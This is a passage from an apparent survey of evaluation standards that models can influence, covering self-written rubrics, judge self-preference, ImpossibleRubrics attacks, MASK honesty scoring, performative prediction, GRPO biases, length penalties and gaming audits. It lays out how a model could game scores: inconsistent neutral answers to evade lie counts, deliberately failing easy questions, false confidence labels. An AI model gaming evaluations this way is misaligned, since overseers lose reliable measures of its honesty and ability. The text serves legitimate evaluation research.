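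The model also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass, so one good criterion earns as much as ten good ones. The method's main limitation is that it needs an answer key. Sheng and colleagues report that models improved even when the reward came only from the rubrics, but the key still determined which criteria counted. An open-ended request such as the trial summary has no comparable check.

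### When someone else writes the rubric or the answer

Most other work on generated rubrics doesn't let the assessed model write its own. *EvoRubrics* (2026), for example, trains a separate model to write them, though it still updates the two models together. Such studies show how much opportunity a model would have to manipulate its own standard, but not whether it would.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models from 2024 or earlier write rubrics and use them to score text from other systems. They first checked whether each model gave the same scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. They describe agreement as typically 70 to 90%, though it fell below 70% in nine of the twenty combinations of model and dataset.

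They then gave the same rubric to several models. On everyday dialogue, the models' scores agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.73 to 0.81 for rubrics written by Llama 3.3 and 0.40 to 0.78 for those written by GPT-4o. On biomedical summaries, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.19. Models using human-written rubrics also did poorly there, with correlations of at most 0.30 with human scores. In a specialised field, then, the standard may depend heavily on which model applies the rubric, as well as on the rubric's wording.

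Judges can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used fixed rubrics and studied the model only as a judge. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed, so the researchers knew the right verdict. GPT-5 judged its own failing code to be passing about 20 times as often as it did failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some models showed no bias.

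GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. It was zero in the easiest group. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, though, so a large ratio can come from a small number of errors. On IFEval, where code can check whether the instructions were followed, most models had ratios only slightly above 1, and few of the differences from 1 were statistically significant.

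On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of models did, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. A panel of judges reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't remove it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the judge and the trained model both came from the Qwen3 family, so the judge's preference for its own family could have inflated the figures for how often the model met its own rubrics, but it couldn't have affected the IFEval scores.

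### Rubrics that reward a dishonest answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether generated rubrics reward dishonesty. Each of their tasks supplies some documents and demands a conclusion that the documents can't support. In one, the user wants a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents contain no such figure. The test has four steps:

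1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest answer under the rubric.
4. Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, a list of what the evidence does and doesn't allow.

The attack succeeds if its answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. For the ivermectin task, a generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't provide a probability, scored 36.

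Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 hard tasks, success rates ranged from 36% to 98%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of three models' rubrics had already failed. Rubrics based on the certificates had no failures on the same 45 tasks, so failure wasn't inevitable. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5.

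The success rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that applied the certificates. The success rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison doesn't show which checker was most accurate.

In almost all of these tests, one model wrote the rubric and another wrote the attack. Opus 5 did both in one condition, but its instructions for writing the rubric didn't mention a later attack, and it had no reward for leaving a gap. Its rubrics were also the hardest to exploit. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's attacks against them succeeded about as often as Opus 5's, at 33%.

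The gaps therefore appeared without any incentive to create them. They also varied between attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks, attacks succeeded against some rubrics but not others. Training that rewards a model for satisfying its own rubric would have both weak and strong rubrics to select from at the start.

An evaluator can look for such gaps before training begins. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one program writes bad answers that satisfy a rubric, and another revises the rubric until those answers fail. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%. This protection depends on someone other than the assessed model deciding the final rubric.

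### Judging honesty by the model's own belief

A test of honesty has a good reason to take its standard from the model. Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake isn't lying, so comparing a statement with the facts measures knowledge as well as honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare it with the model's belief instead. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and it works as follows:

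1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide.
2. In separate prompts without that pressure, the researchers ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
3. A language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, MASK counts a lie. If the model avoids the question under pressure, it counts an evasion. If its neutral answers are inconsistent or show that it doesn't know, it has "no belief" on that question. (One type of example puts the facts in the prompt, so it needs no belief questions.)

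The headline honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. The table shows recalculated results, as percentages, for four of the 32 models in the full results.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Headline score | Honest, among honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |
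| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 44.9 | 30.4 | 55.1 | 35 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has both the best headline score and the lowest share of explicitly honest answers of all 32 models. It rarely lies by this definition because it rarely takes a clear position that contradicts a consistent belief.

### Leaving out questions without a belief

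Ren and colleagues also calculate a version of the score that excludes "no belief" examples from the denominator. Suppose model A has a consistent belief on 90 of 100 questions and lies on 36, while model B has one on 50 and lies on 20. Their headline scores are 64% and 80%. Both lie on 40% of the questions where they have a consistent belief, so both score 60% on the adjusted version.

This affects one of MASK's main findings. Models trained with more computing power had lower headline scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Excluding cases where the model had no stable belief weakened the correlation but didn't reverse it. The correlation disappeared in a stricter version that counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts. Part of the apparent honesty of small models evidently came from having no stable belief to contradict.

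The adjustment is fairer to models that know more, but it still rewards inconsistency. If model A gave inconsistent neutral answers on 18 of the questions it lied about, it would have 72 beliefs and 18 lies. Its headline score would rise from 64% to 82%, and its adjusted score from 60% to 75%. A model can raise its score by removing its worst cases from the count, as it can with accuracy on attempted questions.

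A model could also protect its honesty score by giving the same false answer with and without pressure, so that its statement matched its supposed belief. This would lower MASK's separate accuracy score, which evaluators could notice. Inconsistent answers would also lower accuracy, but they would look like ordinary ignorance.

MASK's results show no sign that models do either on purpose. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, which is the opposite of what this kind of gaming would produce. Models also answered the neutral questions separately, without seeing how the score worked. The risk would be greater if a developer used the score as a training reward.

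### How later studies report the score

Later reports don't always make clear which version of the MASK score they use. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes its score as the fraction of honest answers and gives 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. In the original results, that model was explicitly honest on 24.7% of examples and had a headline score of 55.1%. The newer figure is close to the headline score, so it probably counts evasions and missing beliefs as honest. Altering the model's internal activations raised the score to between 75.5% and 81.2%, but if so, some of the gain could come from more evasions or less consistent beliefs.

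The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a Meta coding model, gives both an honesty score and a normalised one. It reports honesty of about 45% for the model, against 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) compares statements with the model's belief "or the ground truth". The quoted phrase may refer only to the examples with facts in the prompt. If it applied more widely, a sincere mistake could count as a lie, and the score would again mix honesty with knowledge.

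All versions assume that a model's neutral answer reveals what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing that assumption by comparing a model's stated beliefs with its actions. Suppose a model says that each of 200 patients has a 70% chance of having a disease, then recommends treatment for 100 of them. If 85 of those 100 have the disease, but only 55 of the others do, the stated 70% is correct on average. But the model recommended treatment more often for patients who had the disease, so its choices must have used information that the stated 70% leaves out.

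## What happens when the standard is recomputed from the answers it shaped?

A self-written rubric applies to one response. Other standards develop over many rounds, as an evaluator collects answers under one standard and uses them to set the next. A school does this if it sets each year's pass mark at the previous year's average score. No single student can choose the next pass mark, but the students together determine it while aiming for the current one.

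### A cutoff that follows the average

Suppose an evaluator starts with a cutoff t of 0 and resets it after each round to the average score. Suppose also that people try harder when the cutoff is higher, so that the average is 0.3 + 0.5t. The cutoff goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and approaches 0.6, where the average is also 0.6. The distance to 0.6 halves each round because the response factor, the amount the average rises per unit of cutoff, is 0.5.

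Other response factors give different results, even with the same starting point and 0.3. Scores in this table can't go below 0 or above 1.

| Response factor | Cutoff in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 | settles at 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.15, 0.225 | settles at 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0, 0.3, 0.66, 1 | runs to the top of the scale |
| −1.2 | 0, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | alternates forever |

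With a factor of 1.2, every rise in the cutoff causes a larger rise in the average, and the increases stop only at the end of the scale. If the factor is negative, a higher cutoff discourages people. If they react too strongly, the evaluator keeps overcorrecting.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses loops of this form, in which the outcome is a fixed part (here 0.3) plus a response factor times whatever the evaluator last announced. Two successive changes are enough to find the response factor. The cutoff first rose by 0.3 and then by 0.15, so the factor is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, and the loop will settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The evaluator could therefore skip the remaining rounds. The calculation also works for a loop that never settles, but not if the fixed part or the response factor changes over time.

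Hardt also shows that penalising large values when refitting can make a runaway loop settle. Suppose the response factor is 1.2 and the penalty halves each new cutoff, from 0.3 + 1.2t to 0.15 + 0.6t. The loop then settles at 0.375. That number means little by itself because it depends on the size of the penalty, but comparisons between tasks can still be meaningful. A second task with a fixed part of 0.1 and the same response factor would settle at 0.125, so the two results would have the same 3 to 1 ratio as the fixed parts.

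### When refitting converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ is the rule in use, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce in response to it. A loss function measures how badly a rule fits the data. The evaluator finds the rule with the lowest average loss on the current data, puts it into use, collects new data and repeats. Two kinds of rule matter here:

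- A **performatively stable** rule has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. Refitting returns the same rule.
- A **performatively optimal** rule has the lowest loss of all when each rule is judged on the data that it would produce.

The cutoff of 0.6 is stable if the loss is the squared distance between the cutoff and each score, because the average score minimises that loss.

The main theorem gives a condition under which refitting converges to a single stable rule from any starting point. The condition is ε < γ/β, and the three constants have these meanings:

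- ε is the sensitivity of behaviour. If two rules are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart, measured by how far one distribution's probability must move to turn it into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around the best rule. A large γ means that the data pin the best rule down firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how much its slope can change when the data or the rule changes.

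Moving the rule by d shifts the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the rules from any two starting points closer together, and they converge to the same rule. In the cutoff example, γ and β are both 2. If every score moves by half as much as the cutoff, ε is 0.5 and the gap halves in each round, as it did above.

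None of the conditions can simply be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which refitting fails to converge if the loss isn't strongly convex or isn't smooth, or if ε is too large. They also simulated a lender that kept refitting a credit model while applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but never settled when they responded strongly.

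A stable rule may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. If each new forecast matches the last outcome, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, explain that a stable forecast exists if the forecast is a single published number and the outcome varies continuously with it. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

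Evaluators often break that continuity by using thresholds. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), decisions based on a threshold make D(θ) jump, so a stable rule may not exist. Even without jumps, finding a stable rule can be PPAD-hard when people respond strongly, which means no efficient general method is known. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing at random among the rules from successive rounds. This mixture approaches stability without any assumptions about how people respond. For a benchmark, though, it would mean grading similar answers by different rules.

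### Why a settled standard can still be wrong

Suppose people's real skill stays at 0.3 and every point above that comes from filler that the grader mistakes for quality. The average score is still 0.3 + 0.5t, so the evaluator sees the same sequence of cutoffs, settling at 0.6. A stable cutoff therefore shows that the standard agrees with the answers it produced, but not whether those answers are good.

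In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare a stable rule to someone who only hears their own ideas repeated back, and prove that the only stable rule can also be the worst possible one. In a version of their example, the rule is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data take the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each refit sets θ to the latest z, so a rule that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0, which is the only stable rule and has the highest loss.

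| Rule in use | Loss on the data it produces |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.14 |
| 0.56 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 |

A lower loss is better, so each round makes things worse. But each round looks like an improvement to the evaluator, because the new rule does better than the old one on the data already collected. Moving from 1 to 0.75 lowers the loss on those data from −0.25 to −0.28. The data then shift, and the loss rises to −0.14.

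An optimal rule can also differ from what an evaluator wants. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the true chance it produces. The optimal forecast is 70%, although the true chance is then only 65%.

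The optimal forecast is miscalibrated, but its average squared error is 0.2300, compared with 0.2322 for the stable forecast. Its error is lower because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, as it did for rain, but it can reward a false one if the forecast influences the outcome.

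Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal rules are close together when people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. Miller and colleagues point out that the guaranteed maximum distance can be so large that it rules nothing out. An evaluator can check stability by refitting once and seeing whether the rule changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking optimality is much harder because it requires knowing what data every other rule would have produced.

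Better predictions don't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence people, but that such predictions are often undesirable. Trials on a small group may not help either. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case the people in a trial make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. A pass mark that works well for a few cooperative developers could therefore fail once all developers aim for it.

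### Comparing a model with itself

GRPO, the training method described earlier, recomputes its standard at every step from the average and standard deviation of each group's rewards. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If 6 of 8 were right, a right answer would get only +0.58.

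Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread have different effects. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average direction of training unchanged. Suppose a model gets a question right 25% of the time, and training can only shift probability between right and wrong answers. For each unit of reward, a right answer pushes the model towards right answers by 0.75, and a wrong answer pushes it towards wrong answers by 0.25. If every answer earns an extra point, that point adds an average push of 0.25 × 0.75 towards right answers and 0.75 × 0.25 towards wrong ones, which cancel. The same happens if every answer loses a point. Subtracting the average is useful because it makes individual updates less noisy.

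The group average depends partly on the answer being graded, since it includes that answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only rescales the credit each answer gets. In a group of 8, each answer gets seven-eighths of the credit it would get if the average covered only the other seven, and a slightly larger training step makes up the difference.

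Dividing by the spread is different because the spread varies from question to question. The table gives the average push towards right answers when groups are large.

| Share of answers right | Average subtracted | Average subtracted, then divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Compared with a question the model gets right half the time, one it gets right 5% of the time has about a fifth as much influence without the division and over two-fifths as much with it. Liu and colleagues identified this difficulty bias in 2025, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out.

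For large groups, training with the division amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the share of right answers. Raising that share from 5% to 10% on one question would then count for more than raising it from 50% to 58% on another. The model's own results therefore influence how much each question counts, but 2 arcsin √p always increases with p, so the model never gains by getting more answers wrong.

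Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using 215,608 mathematics problems that another model had attempted 64 times each. With large groups, the division would raise the share of training influence held by very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of 8, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Accuracy on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation gave each problem its own adjustable number, so it left out how learning one problem affects others in a language model.

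A small experiment with a real model found little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared versions of GRPO by training a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics for 80 steps. The version without the division, which also dropped a correction for length, was right 52.9% and 54.4% of the time in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. Two runs of the same method would be expected to differ by about that much. The models were all still improving, so longer training could give a different result.

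Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe another bias. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, none scores above or below the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common with hard questions. A model that is right 10% of the time gets all 8 answers wrong in 43% of groups. In the mixed groups that remain, 17.6% of answers are right on average, so the group average overstates the model's usual accuracy. Yang and colleagues find that right answers to hard questions receive too little credit, and that giving hard questions more weight improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.

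Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group average is unbiased if all groups count, including those the model learns nothing from. Their method may therefore help because it gives hard questions more weight, whether or not that corrects an error. In either case, the bias is a property of the training calculation, and the experiments give no sign that a model learned to exploit it.

### When the reward itself depends on the group

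The argument for subtracting an average assumes that each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Some newer rewards break this assumption, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such rewards, GRPO trains the model to produce answers that beat the others in their group, so an answer gains by lowering the others' rewards.

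Suppose a model is meant to reproduce public opinion on a question where 60% of people agree and 40% disagree. Answers are scored in pairs. An "agree" answer earns 1.2 points and a "disagree" answer earns 0.8, but both lose a point if they match. The average reward is highest when the model agrees 60% of the time. When GRPO samples two answers, though, the penalty falls on both or neither, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. Matching answers tie, and "agree" scores higher whenever the answers differ, so training can only push the model towards always agreeing.

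When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on survey questions with two answers per group, the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Its squared error against the real distribution of opinion rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the group's reward, and lowered the error to 0.08.

Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. For a bonus that depends on pairs of answers, GRPO keeps a third of the intended weight with 4 answers and three-sevenths with 8, and the share never reaches a half. In this case, Gao and colleagues predicted the effect and then observed it in a trained model.

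### Penalties that depend on the model's own pass rate

Reasoning models often write far more than an easy question needs. A fixed penalty for length would also shorten the reasoning on hard questions, so several training methods estimate difficulty from how often the model's own answers are right. The model being trained can therefore influence the estimate, unlike in the adaptive tests that take difficulty from other models' results.

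*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the penalty for each token (roughly a short word or part of one) by the share of answers in the group that are right, so the model gets the full length penalty on questions it always gets right and very little on questions it rarely does. In principle, the model could reduce the penalty for long answers by getting some easy questions wrong.

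Deliberately getting an answer wrong to reduce the length penalty would lower the group's total score. Suppose the penalty for a full-length answer is 0.2 points when all 8 answers are right. Each answer then scores 0.8, for a total of 6.4. If one answer is deliberately wrong, the penalty falls to 0.175. The seven right answers score 0.825 each, but the wrong one scores −0.175, so the total drops to 5.6. Failing would raise the total only if the length penalty could exceed the point given for a right answer.

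GRPO removes even the small benefit to the other answers. If all 8 answers are equally long, they get the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. A right answer then scores exactly one point more than a wrong one, however many others are right. The same insensitivity to score changes shared by all the answers ruined the opinion experiment, but here it protects against deliberate failure.

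The results of Xiang and colleagues show no obvious sign of such failure. After training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens without a significant loss of accuracy. On a mixture of three mathematics benchmarks, it used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before this training. If it had been failing easy problems to keep its answers long, accuracy should have fallen and its answers to easy problems should have stayed long.

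The penalty had a large effect even though its overall coefficient was only one ten-millionth, probably because of the division by the spread. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing these small differences by their very small spread produces credits of ordinary size. Easy questions produce many such groups, so they can put strong pressure on length.

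*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the model even less incentive to fail. Its length penalty applies only to answers close to the maximum length. Wrong answers receive the full penalty, and right answers receive the penalty multiplied by the solve rate. If the full penalty for an answer of a given length is 0.5 and the model solves the question a quarter of the time, a right answer loses 0.125 and a wrong one loses 0.5. An answer cut off at the maximum length always receives the full penalty, so the model can't use its whole allowance without a penalty. The 15-billion-parameter model wrote 30 to 50% less after training and did better on four benchmarks. As with Xiang and colleagues, the model could in theory fail on purpose, but the results give no reason to suspect that it did.

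*CODA* (2026) describes ASRR, a method that penalises length only when the group's success rate is above a threshold, and more heavily as the rate rises. Near the threshold, one extra wrong answer could switch off the penalty for the whole group, much like an answer that just crosses a tier boundary. *CODA* raises the more ordinary concern that the method may sacrifice accuracy for shorter answers, which can happen without any attempt to influence the threshold.

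### Standards that keep moving

Some length penalties compare a model with its own recent answers and so have no fixed target. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a correct answer loses reward if it is longer than the average correct answer in its group, with the excess measured in standard deviations. Suppose four correct answers have 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens. The average is 550, and the longest answer is 1.34 standard deviations above it. If the model learns to write half as much, the lengths become 200, 250, 300 and 350, and the longest is still 1.34 standard deviations above the average.

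The penalties are therefore the same as before, and the pressure to shorten continues. This part of the reward sets no length at which answers are short enough. The accuracy reward has to stop the decline, because answers that are too short start to be wrong and lose that reward. The method also weakens the length penalty on hard questions, where cutting the reasoning is most likely to cause mistakes.

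*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty for the whole model instead of for each question. The penalty grows while the model's current accuracy is above a reference of 62% and shrinks while it is below. This loop can settle only where accuracy is 62% or the penalty has fallen to zero.

The reference came from the model's accuracy on the first batch of training questions. The loop therefore settles on a model about as accurate as the original, with any improvement in accuracy converted into shorter answers, whether or not the developer wants that. The reference is also imprecise. The batch had 64 questions with 4 answers each, so the standard error is between about 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on how much the answers to the same question agree. If the true figure were 66%, the error in the reference would make the penalty keep growing until the model had lost 4 points of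 accuracy, even if the model exploited nothing.

### Win rates adjusted for length and style

The same problem affects leaderboards that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to another model's. Judges tend to favour longer answers and those with headings, lists and bold text. AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, began correcting for length in 2024. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, added a correction for length and formatting that year and later made it the default.

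Both corrections use a statistical model to estimate how much length or style affects the result, then calculate what the result would have been if the two answers had matched in length or style. Suppose an extra 200 words raise the log-odds of winning by 1. A model that is no better than its opponent but writes 200 more words wins 73% of the time. Subtracting 1 from its log-odds brings the adjusted win rate to 50%, so padding no longer helps.

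The adjustment makes the standard depend on the response, because a longer answer now has to win more often to get the same score. A model could therefore raise its adjusted score by writing less. If it cuts 200 words that matter little to the judge, its log-odds might fall by only 0.4, giving a plain win rate of 40%. A correction that assumes the cut lowered the log-odds by 1 adds back that full amount, which raises the adjusted win rate to 65%. Estimating the effect of length separately for each model would leave less room for this, but it requires comparisons in which the same model writes answers of different lengths.

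AlpacaEval's developers tested their correction by asking the same models to answer briefly or at length. The plain win rate changed a great deal and the adjusted one much less. So anyone can change a plain win rate with a simple instruction, and the correction removes most of the benefit. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the test isn't evidence that any developer padded or shortened answers to climb a leaderboard. Searching for the length and format that score highest would be a harder test of the correction than a couple of fixed instructions.

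Refitting the correction creates another loop. If developers respond by making their answers about equally long, the new votes contain little information about the effect of length, and the estimate becomes unreliable. If the remaining longer answers are longer because they explain more, the correction removes part of their real quality as if it were length bias. The estimated effect could then stay the same from one update to the next while the leaderboard consistently undervalued thorough answers. Comparing answers that differ in length but contain the same information would reveal the mistake, whereas collecting more votes of the same kind would not.

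## How can an evaluator detect and deter gaming of the choice?

An evaluator who suspects that a model chooses its standard to get a better score can test this by regrading the answers, assigning some standards at random, looking for answers clustered around a cutoff, or changing the payoffs. Each test can miss something that another catches.

### Grading every answer under every standard

Suppose a benchmark grades answers labelled "tentative" more leniently than those labelled "firm". Two models answer the same four questions, and the evaluator scores every answer under both standards. The numbers in this table are invented.

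| Question | A's label | A, firm standard | A, tentative standard | B's label | B, firm standard | B, tentative standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | firm | 0.8 | 0.9 | tentative | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | firm | 0.7 | 0.8 | tentative | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | tentative | 0.4 | 0.7 | tentative | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | firm | 0.6 | 0.8 | tentative | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.80 | | 0.575 | 0.75 |

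Under the labels they chose, B averages 0.75 and A averages 0.70, but B's lead comes entirely from its labels. If the evaluator applies the same standard to both, whether firm or tentative, A is ahead by 0.05.

The table can't show whether B was insincere, because B may really have been unsure of all four answers. An evaluator should also expect a gain from the chosen standard under a proper menu of tiers, where the honest choice scores best. To call the choice dishonest, the evaluator needs an outside estimate of which label each answer deserved, based, for example, on how often the model gets similar questions right.

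Regrading also keeps the text fixed, so it misses any changes the model made to suit the standard. An abstention leaves nothing to regrade unless the evaluator asks for a best guess, as *I-CALM* does.

### Assigning some standards at random

An evaluator can run an easier check by taking a random tenth of the answers, ignoring their labels, and assigning each one a standard at random. In the sure/unsure test from the start, the model is right on 73% of all its answers, so a random batch graded as "unsure" should be about 73% right. With honest labels, the answers the model labels "unsure" are 40% right, 33 points lower. If the model moves ten strong answers into that group, the difference shrinks to 22 points, and if it labels everything "unsure", the difference disappears.

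A small difference may therefore mean that strong answers are mixed in with weak ones, or that the model can't identify which of its answers are weak. The scores alone don't separate these explanations. With 50 "unsure" answers, the share that are right also varies by chance by about 6 percentage points from run to run, so a shift of 11 points is hard to detect. With 200 answers, the variation falls to about 3 points.

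If the evaluator assigns the standard by lottery and announces it before the model writes, the comparison also picks up changes to the answer itself, which regrading misses. A lottery held after the model writes is only a partial version of regrading.

### Looking for answers just past the cutoff

If moving takes effort and agents get the whole reward at the cutoff, they have no reason to go further. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves this for its model, in which every agent who moves stops exactly at the cutoff.

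In the earlier example with a tier boundary at 0.6, a model gained by padding any answer rated between 0.5 and 0.6. If 1,000 answers start with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 100 fall between 0.5 and 0.6 and another 100 between 0.6 and 0.7. Padding empties the lower band and leaves about 200 answers in the upper one, half of them right at the boundary.

Such a heap at the cutoff suggests that agents aimed for it, but not that they gamed the measure. In the same model, agents who honestly improve also stop at the cutoff. A heap can also form without anyone aiming for the cutoff, since trained models tend to state the same few confidence values. An evaluator can check for this by moving the cutoff, because a heap that moves with it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

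The test can also miss gaming. A developer who can't control the rating precisely will aim well past the cutoff, which spreads out the heap. Switching a label from "sure" to "unsure" takes no effort and doesn't involve moving along a scale, so it leaves no heap.

### Changing the payoffs

In the last test, the evaluator keeps the questions fixed, changes what each choice earns, and checks whether the model's choices change. For example, the evaluator could cut the top penalty in certainty-based marking from −6 to −3. Kalai and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Moon ran versions of this test by varying the penalty in the prompt, and found that many models changed their choices little or not at all.

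To detect gaming, an evaluator can check whether the model's labels stop matching its real chances of success when a false label would score better. Responding to the scoring incentives isn't misconduct in itself, since a proper scheme relies on that response.

If changing the stakes in the prompt doesn't change the model's choice, the result is hard to interpret, because training may have left the model with a habit that no longer depends on the prompt. To find such a habit, the evaluator has to change the payoffs during training and compare the resulting models, as Tan and colleagues did. Outside evaluators usually can't train the model, so they can change only the prompt. They should also vary the wording while keeping the stakes fixed, since wording can affect the choice more than the threshold does.

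### The audit condition

A model gains nothing from a false choice under some schemes, such as proper tier menus, truthful calibration measures and ability scores on a common scale. Where it could still gain, the evaluator can check a sample of choices and penalise the false ones.

Let G be the gain from a false choice that nobody catches, q the probability that an audit catches it, and L the total loss when it does. L includes the cancelled gain as well as any fine. Compared with honesty, a false choice earns

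G − qL

on average, so it stops paying when qL is at least G. If the gain is 0.2 and the evaluator audits 10% of answers, the penalty has to be at least 0.2/0.1 = 2. That is steep on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. If the audits overlook half of the false labels they examine, q falls to 5% and the penalty has to be 4.

An audit that only corrects the score barely deters gaming. Getting caught then only cancels the gain, so the loss L equals the gain G, and the expected loss qL is smaller than G unless the evaluator audits everything.

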